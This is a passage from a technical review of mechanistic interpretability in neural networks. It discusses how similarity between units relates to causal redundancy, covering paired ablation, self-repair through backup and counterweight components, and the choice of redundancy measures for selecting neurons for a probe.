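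These results may not carry over to neurons, because an MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, while a head can write in many. If two neurons in a layer have proportional activations and parallel output weights, one can replace the other exactly after rescaling. The measure $S$ is also flawed, because the protocols that Chen and colleagues list allow a rescaling factor of 0. Turning off the minus neuron would undo all the damage from losing the plus neuron, so $S$ would count the minus neuron as a perfect substitute. Opposed heads could therefore be one reason why similarity predicted so little.

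Similarity was a better predictor of causal interaction in a study of whole layers. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how much one layer's output changes what a later layer computes, using the paired-ablation formula with its sign reversed. They kept only the absolute value, which doesn't distinguish layers that compensate for each other from layers that depend on each other. In seven language models, pairs of layers with more similar representations interacted less, with rank correlations from −0.66 to −0.19.

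Kim and Lim also removed blocks of two to four adjacent layers. In six of the models, removing blocks with more similar representations tended to do less damage. The earliest layers may account for much of this pattern, since they were often the least similar and among the most harmful to remove. The pattern did not hold in the seventh model, Amber-7B. Removing its most similar two-layer block raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing its least similar one raised it to only 26.9.

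Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a 781-million-parameter language model that keeps four parallel vectors, or streams, for each token instead of one. They silenced two streams in a layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage this undid. In one of two pairs they describe as similar, restoring one stream undid 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the other undid 81 per cent. In the second pair, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67 per cent. They conclude that similar streams are not always interchangeable. However, restoring stream 1 undid less of the damage than restoring its partner in all three of its pairs, so stream 1 may simply contribute less.

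Adding a pair's two recovery rates and subtracting 1 gives $C$ as a share of the joint damage. This share is 0.55 and 0.49 for the similar pairs and 0.38 to 0.44 for the other four, so the similar pairs were the most causally redundant by this measure. However, Peng and colleagues measured damage by KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after silencing. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams contribute equally and their effects add, silencing one would therefore do a quarter of the damage of silencing both. Each recovery rate would then be 75 per cent, and $C$ would be 0.5 of the joint damage. The high values could therefore come from streams whose effects add, even if neither stream compensates for the loss of the other.

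The clearest claim that similarity and causal redundancy agree comes from particle physics. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that identifies sprays of particles produced by top quarks. They silenced each of the 15 possible pairs among six important attention heads. The three pairs they call most redundant had values of $C$ between −1.51 and −1.50, and their average outputs had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95.

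But they interpret a negative $C$ as redundancy, when it normally means that two components depend on each other. The joint results are also suspicious. Silencing one early head did 1.51 points of damage and silencing its neighbour did 0.73, yet silencing both reportedly did only 0.73. In all four pairs from the same layer, the joint damage matches the damage from one head alone to within about 0.001. The most likely explanation is that the joint test silenced only one head in each of these pairs. If so, the results don't show whether the similar heads are redundant.

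### Self-repair

Even a correct ablation can be misleading, because other components may partly make up for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that had pushed against the answer did so less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so dropout did not cause this compensation.

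Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far the score fell when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

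Part of the recovery after an attention head is removed doesn't depend on backup from other components. Before a model scores the next token, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head often makes this vector smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Silencing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

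Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer, and gradually moved the core neurons' activations from their normal values to those on the partner statement. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

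$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 16 were "relays", which pass on the core's signal, and 52 were "counterweights", which push harder against the verdict as the core's signal grows. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in each model. On this account, a counterweight opposes the verdict all the time, rather than starting only when the core fails, and an ablation releases that opposition.

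The slope also tended to be steeper when the later unit's input weights aligned with the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This is good evidence that the opposition comes from fixed connections. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one main task and chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. On a second task in a small, older model, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. Their account may therefore explain much of self-repair, but not all of it.

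Paired ablation gives the same sign for counterweights as for true backups, so the sign alone can't distinguish them. In the table below, the main component adds 1 to the score when active. The counterweight subtracts 0.7 while the main component is active, and the backup adds 1 only when the main component is inactive.

| Later component | Silence main component | Silence later component | Silence both | $C$ |
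|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Silencing only the later component distinguishes a counterweight, whose removal improves the score, from a backup, whose removal changes nothing. Freezing the final normalisation at its usual value, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, removes the other source of apparent repair.

The replacement value also matters. Setting a core neuron to zero or to its dataset average corresponds to a different $\lambda$ for each statement, so it releases a different amount of opposition each time. Researchers can control this amount by using values from matched statements with the opposite answer.

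Counterweights are also a realistic version of the minus neuron. A counterweight gets part of its input from the core, so their activations are probably correlated. If so, mRMR could discard a neuron as redundant even though it counteracts the one mRMR keeps.

### Latents that read the input and latents that drive the output

Sparse-autoencoder latents can also respond to a concept without making the model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents from two Gemma 2 models on both their response to input and their effect on output. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability that the model produces a token from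 the list.

Latents in the first half of the layers usually had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in roughly the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both. One early latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later latent promoted the word "hair" without firing on it, and amplifying it by the right amount produced coherent sentences about hair.

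Arad and colleagues report that steering, which means changing activations to influence the model's text, is two to three times as effective when they keep only latents with high output scores. That figure compares their results with a benchmark's earlier ones. Compared with using their own unfiltered latents, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (a factor of 1.2). Other differences between the two studies therefore account for part of the larger figure.

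A probe that detects a concept in text can select input latents that do little to make the model produce that concept. The redundancy penalty may make this worse. In a passage about hair, one latent might fire on the word "hair" and another on the tokens just before it. Averaging their activations over each passage could make the two look nearly identical, and mRMR might then discard the one that drives the output. A researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour could first filter latents by output score, but this score measures only a latent's push towards particular words, so it can miss latents that act mainly through later computations.

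### Replacing the redundancy term

A researcher could keep the greedy search but use a redundancy measure that reflects the units' causal roles. The table shows the results of three such measures on the examples from the start of this section.

| Redundancy term | Plus and minus neurons | Geography and politics neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | 1 | 0.19 |
| The same, times similarity of output weights | −1 | at most 0.19 |
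| Correlation of attributions | −1 | −0.10 |
| Paired ablation ($C$) | 0 | 1.62 |

**Output weights.** For two neurons in the same layer, the correlation between the vectors they write is

$$\rho(a_i,a_j)\,\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

This is 1 for true copies and −1 for the plus and minus neurons, so a rule that penalises only positive values would keep both opposed neurons. It is also 1 for two neurons whose activations and output weights are both opposite, because they have the same effect. The calculation needs no extra runs of the model.

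Comparing neurons' output weights ignores what later components read. If the output weights of the geography and politics neurons each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the input weights of a later neuron, their similarity to each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The comparison is also less meaningful across layers, because a later layer may transform what an earlier one wrote. Zhang and Wang used the similarity of output directions to count redundant latents, and Chen's team found that the similarity of heads' outputs didn't predict whether one head could substitute for another. Ahmad and colleagues measured the alignment between one unit's output weights and another's input weights, which may be a better guide to which units interact.

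**Attributions.** An attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to the answer on one particular input. A common version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the answer's score, which is how fast the score changes with the activation:

$$r_i(x)=a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial\,\text{score}(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

The researcher then correlates $r_i$ and $r_j$ over many inputs, keeping the sign. Computing the attributions of all the neurons takes one forward and one backward pass per input, roughly three times the compute of a forward pass alone. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, list attribution patterns among the established ways to compare units, along with activation patterns and the examples that activate each unit most.

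In a separate test on an image model, Chen and colleagues trained predictors of substitutability on different kinds of information. Predictors that used gradients from later layers reached a rank correlation of 0.47, while those that used only the forward pass reached at most 0.28. This is encouraging, but the test again used attention heads and didn't involve selecting units for a probe.

Attributions fail to show that two units are redundant when either one is enough. On questions where both the geography and politics neurons fire, removing just one has no effect, so both attributions are zero. When only one fires, it receives the whole attribution. On questions with a country answer, the correlation between their attributions is −0.10 even when each attribution is the neuron's exact effect, so the neurons look distinct.

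Of the three measures, only paired ablation detects that the geography and politics neurons can stand in for each other. It also takes by far the most computation. Selecting eight neurons from a shortlist of 50 takes 50 single ablations and 322 paired ones, each over the whole test set. With 1,000 passages, that is 372,000 runs of the model. The shortlist should contain the neurons that best predict the concept, because choosing neurons by the effect of ablating each one alone would exclude those with good backups.

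Studies have already used paired ablation on attention heads, layers and streams. Ahmad and colleagues also cite a 2026 method for finding backup components, in which Gong and colleagues silence the main components first and then check which others become more important.

If $C$ were the only redundancy term, copies whose effects add could fill the probe again, because their $C$ is zero. A researcher who wants a compact probe should keep the activation penalty and use $C$ to describe how the selected neurons relate to one another and to the neurons left out.

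Testing pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If any one of three neurons is enough to preserve the output, silencing any two changes nothing, and all three pairs have a $C$ of zero. Separating the joint effect of $k$ components from the effects of all the smaller groups takes $2^k$ runs per input. Kim and Lim stopped at six layers, which takes 64 runs. For 20 neurons, it would take more than a million.
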